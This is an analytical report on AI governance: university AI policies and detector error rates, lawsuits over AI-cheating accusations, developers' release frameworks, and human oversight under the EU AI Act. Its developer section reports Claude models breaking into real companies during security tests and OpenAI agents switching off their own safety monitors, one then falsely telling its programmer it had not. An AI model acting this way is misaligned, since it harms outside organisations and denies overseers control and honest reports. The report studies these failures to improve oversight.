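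Georgia Tech lets students use their own AI tools with their own data without approval. This exemption is sensible, because requiring approval would immediately make most students shadow AI users. But it leaves the university with no logs of this use and no way to switch it off, so its control over students' AI use depends almost entirely on the work they hand in.

### What the policy documents show

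Georgia Tech's division of authority is typical of large American public universities. *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LaFrance, 2026) examined about 400 web pages and documents from the 50 state flagship universities, collected in January 2025 and updated that August.

| Feature | Universities (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Leaves decisions about AI in teaching to the course | 50 |
| Gives central guidance on data and tools | 46 |
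| Offers instructors sample wording for a syllabus | 44 |
| Mentions AI in its academic integrity code | 17 |
| Requires students to disclose AI use | 15 |
| Requires approved tools in some settings | 7 |

LaFrance explains the pattern with a 1983 theory by Burton Clark, in which the state, the market and academics compete to steer universities. Academics have kept control of teaching, while administrators control data protection and purchasing, where the law already holds the university responsible. A university that writes no binding rule leaves teaching decisions to the instructor by default, which makes the unanimous result for teaching less surprising. Because instructors decide, a student taking five courses may face five different rules. At 33 of the flagships, the panel that judges an AI case must also apply an integrity code that doesn't mention AI.

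McDonald, Johri and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, read documents from 116 American universities in the top research category, R1. Of these, 73 (63%) encouraged the use of generative AI and 48 (41%) gave detailed guidance for the classroom, so at least 25 encouraged it without such guidance. Most of the advice was about writing, though half of the universities mentioned code or science work, usually vaguely. The documents date from the first year after ChatGPT's release and are now mainly of historical interest.

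Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *A Framework for Developing University Policies on Generative AI Governance* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 124 documents, all issued by November 2024, from 110 leading universities in the United States, Japan and China. It describes American universities as stressing faculty autonomy, Japanese ones ethics and risk under government guidance, and Chinese ones as putting applications before policy within a centralised system. But 80 of the documents came from the 31 American universities, 37 from the 37 Japanese ones and only seven from the 42 Chinese ones. That is enough to show that the Chinese universities had published little, but it is weak evidence of how they govern AI. The study also left out rules issued by departments and individual instructors, who do much of the governing, at least in the United States.

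Byun (2026), in *Comparative Analysis Of Institutional Perceptions Of Artificial Intelligence In University Education*, found mostly neutral and flexible policies at 37 of the world's top 100 universities. Flexible policies may not settle disputes. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), a study of Australian universities, criticizes earlier policy surveys for listing rules without testing what a reader could conclude from them about the same contested conduct. For example, a student in a course that bans generative AI might smooth a few sentences with Grammarly, a grammar checker that now also writes text. A survey would record the ban, but the student and the professor could disagree about whether it covers this use.

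*Governing generative AI in higher education* (Crompton, Burke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 experts from 22 countries or locations using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. Most of them (88%) wanted both binding policies and non-binding guidelines, four wanted guidelines alone, and nobody wanted policies alone. Eighteen warned against relying heavily on formal policy while the technology is changing so fast.

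The panel agreed on eight areas that a university should cover: academic integrity, ethical use, privacy, equitable access, AI literacy, integration into teaching, human oversight, and institutional support. It would require a person to review any AI output that affects a student's evaluation, while Georgia Tech uses the weaker "should". The study collected opinions from panellists who also helped write the paper, so their agreement is not evidence that universities with all eight policies catch more errors. Many of the recommendations would be hard to oppose, but universities face difficult choices when two areas conflict, for example when checking for cheating requires software that stores students' drafts.

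### What happens in courses

None of these studies included classroom observation. Digital Watch's *Universities back generative AI but guidance remains uneven*, a summary of the R1 study, reports the researchers' caution that policy statements may not reflect what instructors and students do.

*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) measures whether instructors carried out a policy. A small private university asked every instructor to put a statement about AI in the syllabus, and coders checked more than 3,300 syllabi over five semesters. The number without a statement fell from 107 in fall 2023 to 23 in fall 2025, even though the university was collecting more syllabi by then. The university therefore knew how many courses had ignored its rule. Few universities could learn this from the policies in the document studies.

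The best-known result is that complete bans fell from 57% of courses to 23%. Part of that drop probably comes from a change in the form. Until spring 2024, instructors had to label the whole course prohibited, permitted or required. From fall 2024 they could label each assignment separately, so a professor who objected to AI only in the final exam no longer had to ban it everywhere. Complete bans fell from 52% to 32% in the semester when the form changed. They fell again under the new form, to 23% over the following year, which is better evidence that instructors changed their minds. Over the same year, the share of courses with at least one prohibited use rose from 52% to 59%, so instructors seem to have become more specific as well as more permissive.

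Sabourin reports a more than five-fold increase in courses requiring AI, from 14 to 79. Because the number of syllabi also grew, the share rose by less, from about 3% to 9%. A syllabus also doesn't show whether students followed it, or whether the instructor would have noticed if they hadn't.

Evidence on students' behaviour comes mainly from surveys. HEPI (2026), a British think tank, reports that 95% of 1,054 full-time undergraduates used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI to support assessed work. Students reported their own use, and Kortext, a company that sells digital learning tools, sponsored the survey. The 94% includes permitted uses, such as asking for an explanation of a difficult theory, so it does not measure how many students cheated.

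British evidence also suggests that rules vary in practice even within a university. *New research reveals the variability of policies, practices and student experience* (2026), from QAA, the UK's quality agency for higher education, reports that departments, modules and individual staff apply the same policy inconsistently, which confuses students and staff. Such inconsistency is to be expected when universities leave the decision to each course, but the finding draws on roundtable discussions and does not measure how common the problem is.

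### Detectors as an opaque algorithm

Many universities have tried to detect forbidden AI use with software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, which means they are using an opaque algorithm to judge people. A typical detector is a statistical model trained on human and AI writing that scores each essay on features such as how predictable its wording is. Plagiarism software lets a professor compare the essay with the matching source. Jonathan Bailey, a plagiarism consultant quoted in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*, calls AI detectors "black boxes" because they offer nothing comparable to check.

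How far a university can trust an AI detector's flag depends on what share of essays are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones (its false-positive rate). The table applies these hypothetical rates to 10,000 essays in courses that ban AI.

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
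| AI-written essays flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Human essays | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Human essays flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged essays | 890 | 258 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 10% | 38% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In general, if a share *b* of essays is AI-written and the detector has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the innocent share of flagged students is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]. With the rates used here, half the flagged students are innocent when about 1.2% of essays are AI-written. A professor whose students rarely cheat should therefore trust a flag less than a colleague whose students cheat often, though neither is likely to know the true rate of cheating.

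Universities often decide misconduct cases on whether guilt is more likely than not. In the right-hand column, a flagged student has a 62% probability of being guilty, so the flag alone would meet that standard. A panel that relied only on the flag would punish 160 guilty students and 98 innocent ones, while 40 other students who had used AI would not be flagged.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 40 essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 33% chance of at least one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles machine text while rarely flagging most classmates.

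*Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites the best-known measured rate, from a 2023 test in which seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English as AI-written. Both detectors and language models have changed since then, so 61% is a poor estimate for a detector on sale today, but it is still a good reason to ask for separate error rates for different groups of students.

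A university can measure the false-positive rate itself by running the detector on essays that students wrote under supervision. If the detector flags none of about 300 such essays, that would support a rate below 1%, by the rule of three. The sample should include many second-language writers, and the university would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the software.

LaFrance reports that many flagship universities now tell instructors not to base a misconduct finding solely on an AI detector's score, and that some discourage detectors altogether. Instructors are usually advised to look for other evidence, but their own suspicions can also be wrong. FE Week, a British newspaper on further education, reports that a study for the awarding body NCFE found that the supposed signs of AI text, such as superficial answers or drifting from the question, were also common in weaker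 students' work. A professor who sees a 90% score and then notices that the essay is superficial may therefore have very little new evidence.

### What courts have required

In January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber of a New York trial court annulled a private university's finding against a first-year student with autism (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The student, Orion Newby, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in Adelphi's support programme. The professor gave it zero after the AI detector in Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby said he had used Grammarly but denied that AI had written the essay, and sent the university the results of two other detectors that gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

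Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, but that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed to the same officer, who rejected the appeal two days later.

New York judges reviewing a private university's discipline ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Marber found that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that Adelphi had not let Newby have an adviser, and that the officer had not considered the contrary detector results. Marber also found that the appeal was not meaningful because it went to the person who had made the original decision. Adelphi argued that the right to an adviser belonged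 to a different code of conduct, but Marber found nothing in that code that exempted plagiarism cases. The judge ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

The ruling does not settle whether detectors are accurate. Turnitin's score of 100% and the rival detectors' scores of 0% cannot both be good evidence, but Marber did not have to decide which was wrong. A university could appoint a separate appeals officer, allow advisers, read everything the student sends and still believe Turnitin's score. The court corrected the record almost 14 months after the officer's finding, and Newsday reports that the family's legal costs reached six figures, which few students could afford to spend contesting a required workshop.

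A fuller procedure helped the University of Minnesota, a public institution, keep its decision. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) describes the case of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the university expelled for using AI in an exam that prohibited it. Yang had months of notice, an advocate and a formal hearing at which both sides questioned witnesses. The panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals found that substantial evidence supported the panel. A federal court had dismissed a separate suit over due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, in October 2025.

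The courts examined whether each university had a proper process and some reasonable basis for its finding. They did not test whether the graders could tell AI writing from human writing, and the NCFE study gives some reason to doubt that they could. Yang faced much more serious consequences than a workshop, because expulsion also ended Yang's legal right to stay in the United States, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*.

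References are much easier to check than style. Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over a thesis that included fabricated references. A panel can look for a cited article in a library catalogue, and the student can produce a copy if it exists. A false reference does not prove that AI invented it, but a student who submits one must account for it whether or not AI was involved.

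Students accused of misusing AI have challenged the accusations through university appeals and in court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated assignments. *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) describes a suit by a French-born executive MBA student at Yale, who alleges that the university pressed for a false confession and discriminated against a non-native speaker. According to Government Technology, a University of Michigan undergraduate alleges being falsely accused and denied disability accommodations during the appeal. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that the student is not allowed to sue under a pseudonym. Students who challenge such accusations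 in court may therefore have to be publicly identified with them.

### Changing the assessment instead

A university can also set work that makes secret AI use harder or less useful. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, now argues that universities should assess how students develop and defend their work. The Delphi panel similarly suggested oral exams, in-class work, and assignments in which students document their thinking and AI use.

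Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* says that researchers sent freedom of information requests to 120 UK universities in 2024 and found that 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that count, and few supervised them all. The figures come from a report for Policy Exchange, a think tank that wants unsupervised remote exams banned. According to Goldbach, research for the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, found that students could use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little effort, sometimes in minutes. The research drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, so it shows what people in universities believe more than how many students cheat.

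Supervision prevents some of the misconduct that detectors are meant to identify afterwards, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a score. But a three-hour exam cannot test whether a student can research a question for two months, and some disabled students will find an oral exam much harder than an essay. Switching from detectors to supervision would replace false accusations with marks that understate some students' ability, which is a smaller harm but may affect more people.

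Talking to students about their essays lets universities keep the long assignment, but it takes time. Fifteen minutes for each of the 10,000 essays would take 2,500 hours. Talking only to the 258 students flagged in the right-hand column of the table would take about 65 hours and give the innocent ones a chance to explain themselves, but it would miss the 40 AI-written essays that the detector did not flag. A random sample of 500 would take 125 hours and catch few people, since it would include only about ten of the 200 AI-written essays, but students who know they may have to explain their argument have more reason to understand it.

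Administrators can buy a detector for the whole university with one contract, but redesigning assessment is up to hundreds of instructors. McDonald and colleagues warned early on that extensive revision of teaching could burden instructors. According to the Office for Students' *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), institutions also want more clarity about how the regulator's conditions of registration apply to AI. A university short of staff time could start with one supervised or oral component in each course that counts towards a degree, and let instructors decide the rest of the assessment.

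## How AI developers decide whether their own models are safe to release

A university or company that buys an AI system sees little more than its answers. The developer that trained the model can also inspect its weights, rerun it thousands of times and search the records of every test. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind have this access to their own models, but it isn't enough to give them effective control.

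All three publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that base the company's precautions on a model's abilities. A framework starts from capability thresholds, written descriptions of abilities that would be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science education make a chemical or biological weapon. Staff run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, Anthropic's safeguards include software that screens prompts and answers, limited exemptions for trusted users, and protection of the model's weights against theft. Staff then assess the remaining risk, and senior people decide whether to release the model.

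OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | In-house experts | An in-house Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The CEO or someone the CEO names |
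| Role of the board | Hears of the decision afterwards; must approve it, along with a separate trust, if the case depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose | Can reverse the decision |
| When outsiders review the case | Compulsory in some cases, otherwise by choice | By choice |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires staff to write a safety case, an argument that the risks are manageable, before the company launches a model that has reached one of these levels. An internal governance body judges whether the case is good enough.

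None of the frameworks gives an outsider a veto. The CEO who can delay a release also answers for the revenue it would bring in. Anthropic makes bad decisions harder to hide, however. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

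### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next risk level. A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally.

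Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some force, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but it will rarely have that evidence in a close race.

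OpenAI's policy has a similar escape clause. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the same policy, adds that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

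The frameworks can still slow a company down. In August 2026 OpenAI evaluated Astra, a model it was still developing, and within days concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also announced monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, and planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. A threshold should lead a company to act even when the result is uncertain, as OpenAI did here.

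### When the evidence straddles the threshold

Some thresholds are much harder to apply. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. Twice the rate means two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and twice the rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

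METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure from inside Anthropic how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

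The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so honest people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

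Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that the company itself judges to have crossed the automation threshold. The trust can also request a review at any time, but otherwise Anthropic decides whether one is due.

Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access anyway. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an October review of a different part of the risk report, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed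 nothing.

Even limited access lets outsiders find mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

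The public usually sees the thresholds and the result, but not the discussion in between. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) argues that existing transparency frameworks examine models, data and procedures but neglect the organisational decisions behind them. Readers of Anthropic's policy can learn that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but not what happens if they disagree.

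### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a sealed environment with made-up targets. Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, both assumed the environment had no internet connection, and the models were told this in their instructions, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

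| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | A model breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops its security tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
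| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes an account |
| August | It finds the January incident while gathering records for METR |

Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of looking, but nobody looked until about three months after the earliest of them. The January case went undetected for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything either.

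A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The three incidents found in July came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

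Nobody knew about the break-ins, so nobody at Anthropic could stop them. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems before the public registry's security software removed it about an hour later. Another model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, which looked reassuring in July. But when Anthropic later reran that model from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack.

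Anthropic's access to its own models was most useful after the cybersecurity incidents, when it allowed an experiment that a deployer could not have run. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that they were in a simulation. Researchers then edited the record of the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the internet was real, and ran the model again. It mostly still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Even so, it found no single root cause, and its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

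After the incidents, Anthropic began running software that blocks an attempted escape in real time, ends the test and alerts a person. Outside testers must now verify that the environment is sealed before every test and tell the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic also added a test based on the incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A simulation may not predict what a model does on the real internet, but 30% is still a high rate for a known fault. Anthropic's policy requires a strong argument that a model is safe but sets no maximum for rates like this, so the people who want to release the model decide whether 30% is acceptable.

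More monitoring will also give people more warnings to review. During an overhaul of its training in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating. Its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

### OpenAI's agents that switched off their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had twice weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding work, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the first failure to 3 October, when an agent switched off security alerts after a programmer had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later another agent removed its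 own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

OpenAI published its account on 20 October, 17 days after the first case. It had seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off. The company had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid monitoring.

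The second agent ran on GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI had announced "universal monitoring" for Astra, which depended on agents not interfering with their monitors. COSO's rule about separating configuration from approval applies here too. OpenAI can take away an agent's permission to remove a monitor without knowing why the agent removed it. The false denial is harder to deal with, because asking the agent what it did is the quickest check a programmer has.

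Investigators can't always rely on the records either. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fake. That is a serious weakness for a company that detects misbehaviour mainly by searching transcripts.

### Staff who disagree

People inside the companies know more about unreleased models than any outside reviewer. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied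 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

The report gives no count of the employees who hold this view, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. But Anthropic's reply fits the incidents well. Its models broke into other organisations during testing, and OpenAI's agents disabled their monitors during internal work, so withholding the models from release would not have prevented either incident. Anthropic's policy does cover internal models, but it allows 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that one poses significantly greater risks. The test runs in which models broke into outside systems lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

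Staff can report safety concerns only if they know what they may say and to whom. Anthropic promises in its policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also go to a board member. The policy is voluntary, though, and the board can change it.

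A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the security incidents addresses this by permitting employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

### Whether the disclosures are good news

A defender of the developers could point out that nearly everything known about these failures comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic searched its records though no victim had complained, notified the victims within days, published findings that embarrassed it and then corrected its explanation. After finding the fourth incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Counting disclosed incidents is a bad way to rank companies, because a developer that never searches has fewer to disclose.

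The timing supports a less favourable reading. Anthropic already had the records of the April break-ins but began its search only after a competitor disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's agents were able to remove monitors two months after the company had promised to monitor Astra everywhere. At both companies, staff gave models the means to cause harm before anyone had checked that the safeguard worked. The disclosures mainly show that the companies could investigate well once they knew where to look.

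Anthropic's new monitors may close part of that gap. In its own tests, the live blocking software reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classed the targets as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. Anthropic ran these tests on failures it already knew about, and it thinks its evaluations probably still have other gaps.

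## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Many controls on AI depend on human review. COSO wants companies to block or escalate uncertain outputs, Georgia Tech's administrators must verify AI output before relying on it, and Anthropic's new monitoring software alerts staff when a model tries to escape a test. These controls work only if the reviewer can tell a bad output from a good one and acts on that judgment. In experiments, people often fail to do this and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one.

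### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law's text as of July 2026, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to do five things. The table's examples are for a recruiter whose software ranks applicants.

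| Overseers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Know that it handles career breaks badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember how tempting it is to accept a high score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Interview somebody the software ranked last |
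| Stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

Correcting the effects of an error depends more on the deployer, whose duties are set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

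None of these duties applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules for areas such as hiring and education start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises when the deployer's staff use the system. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and screen design. A provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but it cannot stop a bank from giving one recruiter 300 applications on a Friday afternoon. Article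 26 does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide training and support could plausibly be read to cover it.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still be too busy to resist it. A regulator would then struggle to prove that the bias occurred, because a single wrong decision can have many causes. An expert witness would need a series of decisions, perhaps with time stamps showing that the recruiter spent four seconds on each.

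Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and they want this to apply to deployers as well as providers. The draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards body DIN lists as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the final version may well leave the imbalance between providers and deployers in place.

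### Approving, monitoring and reviewing totals

Organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" for several different jobs, and each catches different errors.

| Job | Example in hiring | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A recruiter signs off every rejection | Obvious errors, before they do harm | Plausible errors, and patterns across applicants |
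| Monitoring with power to intervene | A recruiter watches the rankings and steps in when something looks wrong | Sudden faults | Errors in files that nobody opens |
| Reviewing totals | An analyst compares each month's results for different groups | Bias and falling accuracy | Single mistakes, and harm already done |

Requiring a person to approve every output may not amount to oversight, although it sounds like the most careful option. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) cites a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which that person is part of the process that produces the output. Under this taxonomy, oversight comes from someone outside the normal process who can correct or stop it. A recruiter who approves every rejection out of habit, for example, leaves the software's results unchanged.

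Some errors can't be seen in any single case. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. A recruiter who reads the files one at a time may find every decision reasonable. An analyst who compares the rates can't conclude much from such small numbers either, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the tool selected 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Failing the provider's 80% test would still not settle whether the company had broken discrimination law.

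Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. In their medical examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, while a system designer watches for falling accuracy across many patients. This is sensible, but a hospital would still need to find out whether the radiologist's corrections improve the reports.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the probability that the system's output is right, *c* the probability that the reviewer fixes a wrong output, and *f* the probability that the reviewer spoils a right one. Without review, accuracy is *a*. With review, the outputs that end up right are the ones the system got right and the reviewer left alone, *a*(1 − *f*), plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy:

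(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

The table shows 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who fixes half of the wrong ones and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. These rates are invented.

| Accuracy before review | Wrong outputs fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Accuracy after review | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% | +6.0 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% | −3.9 |
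| 99.9% | 0.5 | 50 | 95.0% | −4.9 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Review fixes as many answers as it spoils when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), which here is about 91%. A company that replaces a 90% system with a 98% one and keeps the same review process could lose some of the improvement. At 98%, a reviewer who fixes half the errors would have to spoil no more than about 1% of the right answers to be useful.

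In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool called DocBot diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If doctors always replaced DocBot's diagnoses with their own, the hospital's accuracy would fall to 80%. To raise it above 90%, they must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. They therefore need some sign of which diagnoses are wrong, such as a symptom missing from DocBot's data.

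The formula is a simplification, because a letter or summary may be mostly right, and a reviewer may spot an invented reference but replace it with another wrong one. The values of *c* and *f* can also change with the reviewer's workload and the system's error rate. But organisations need both values to know whether their reviewers are helping, and few measure either.

### When some errors cost more than others

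Accuracy counts all errors equally. If missing an error does *K* times as much harm as spoiling a correct output, review is worthwhile when *K*(1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. For a system that is 98% accurate and the same reviewer, *K* has to be above 4.9.

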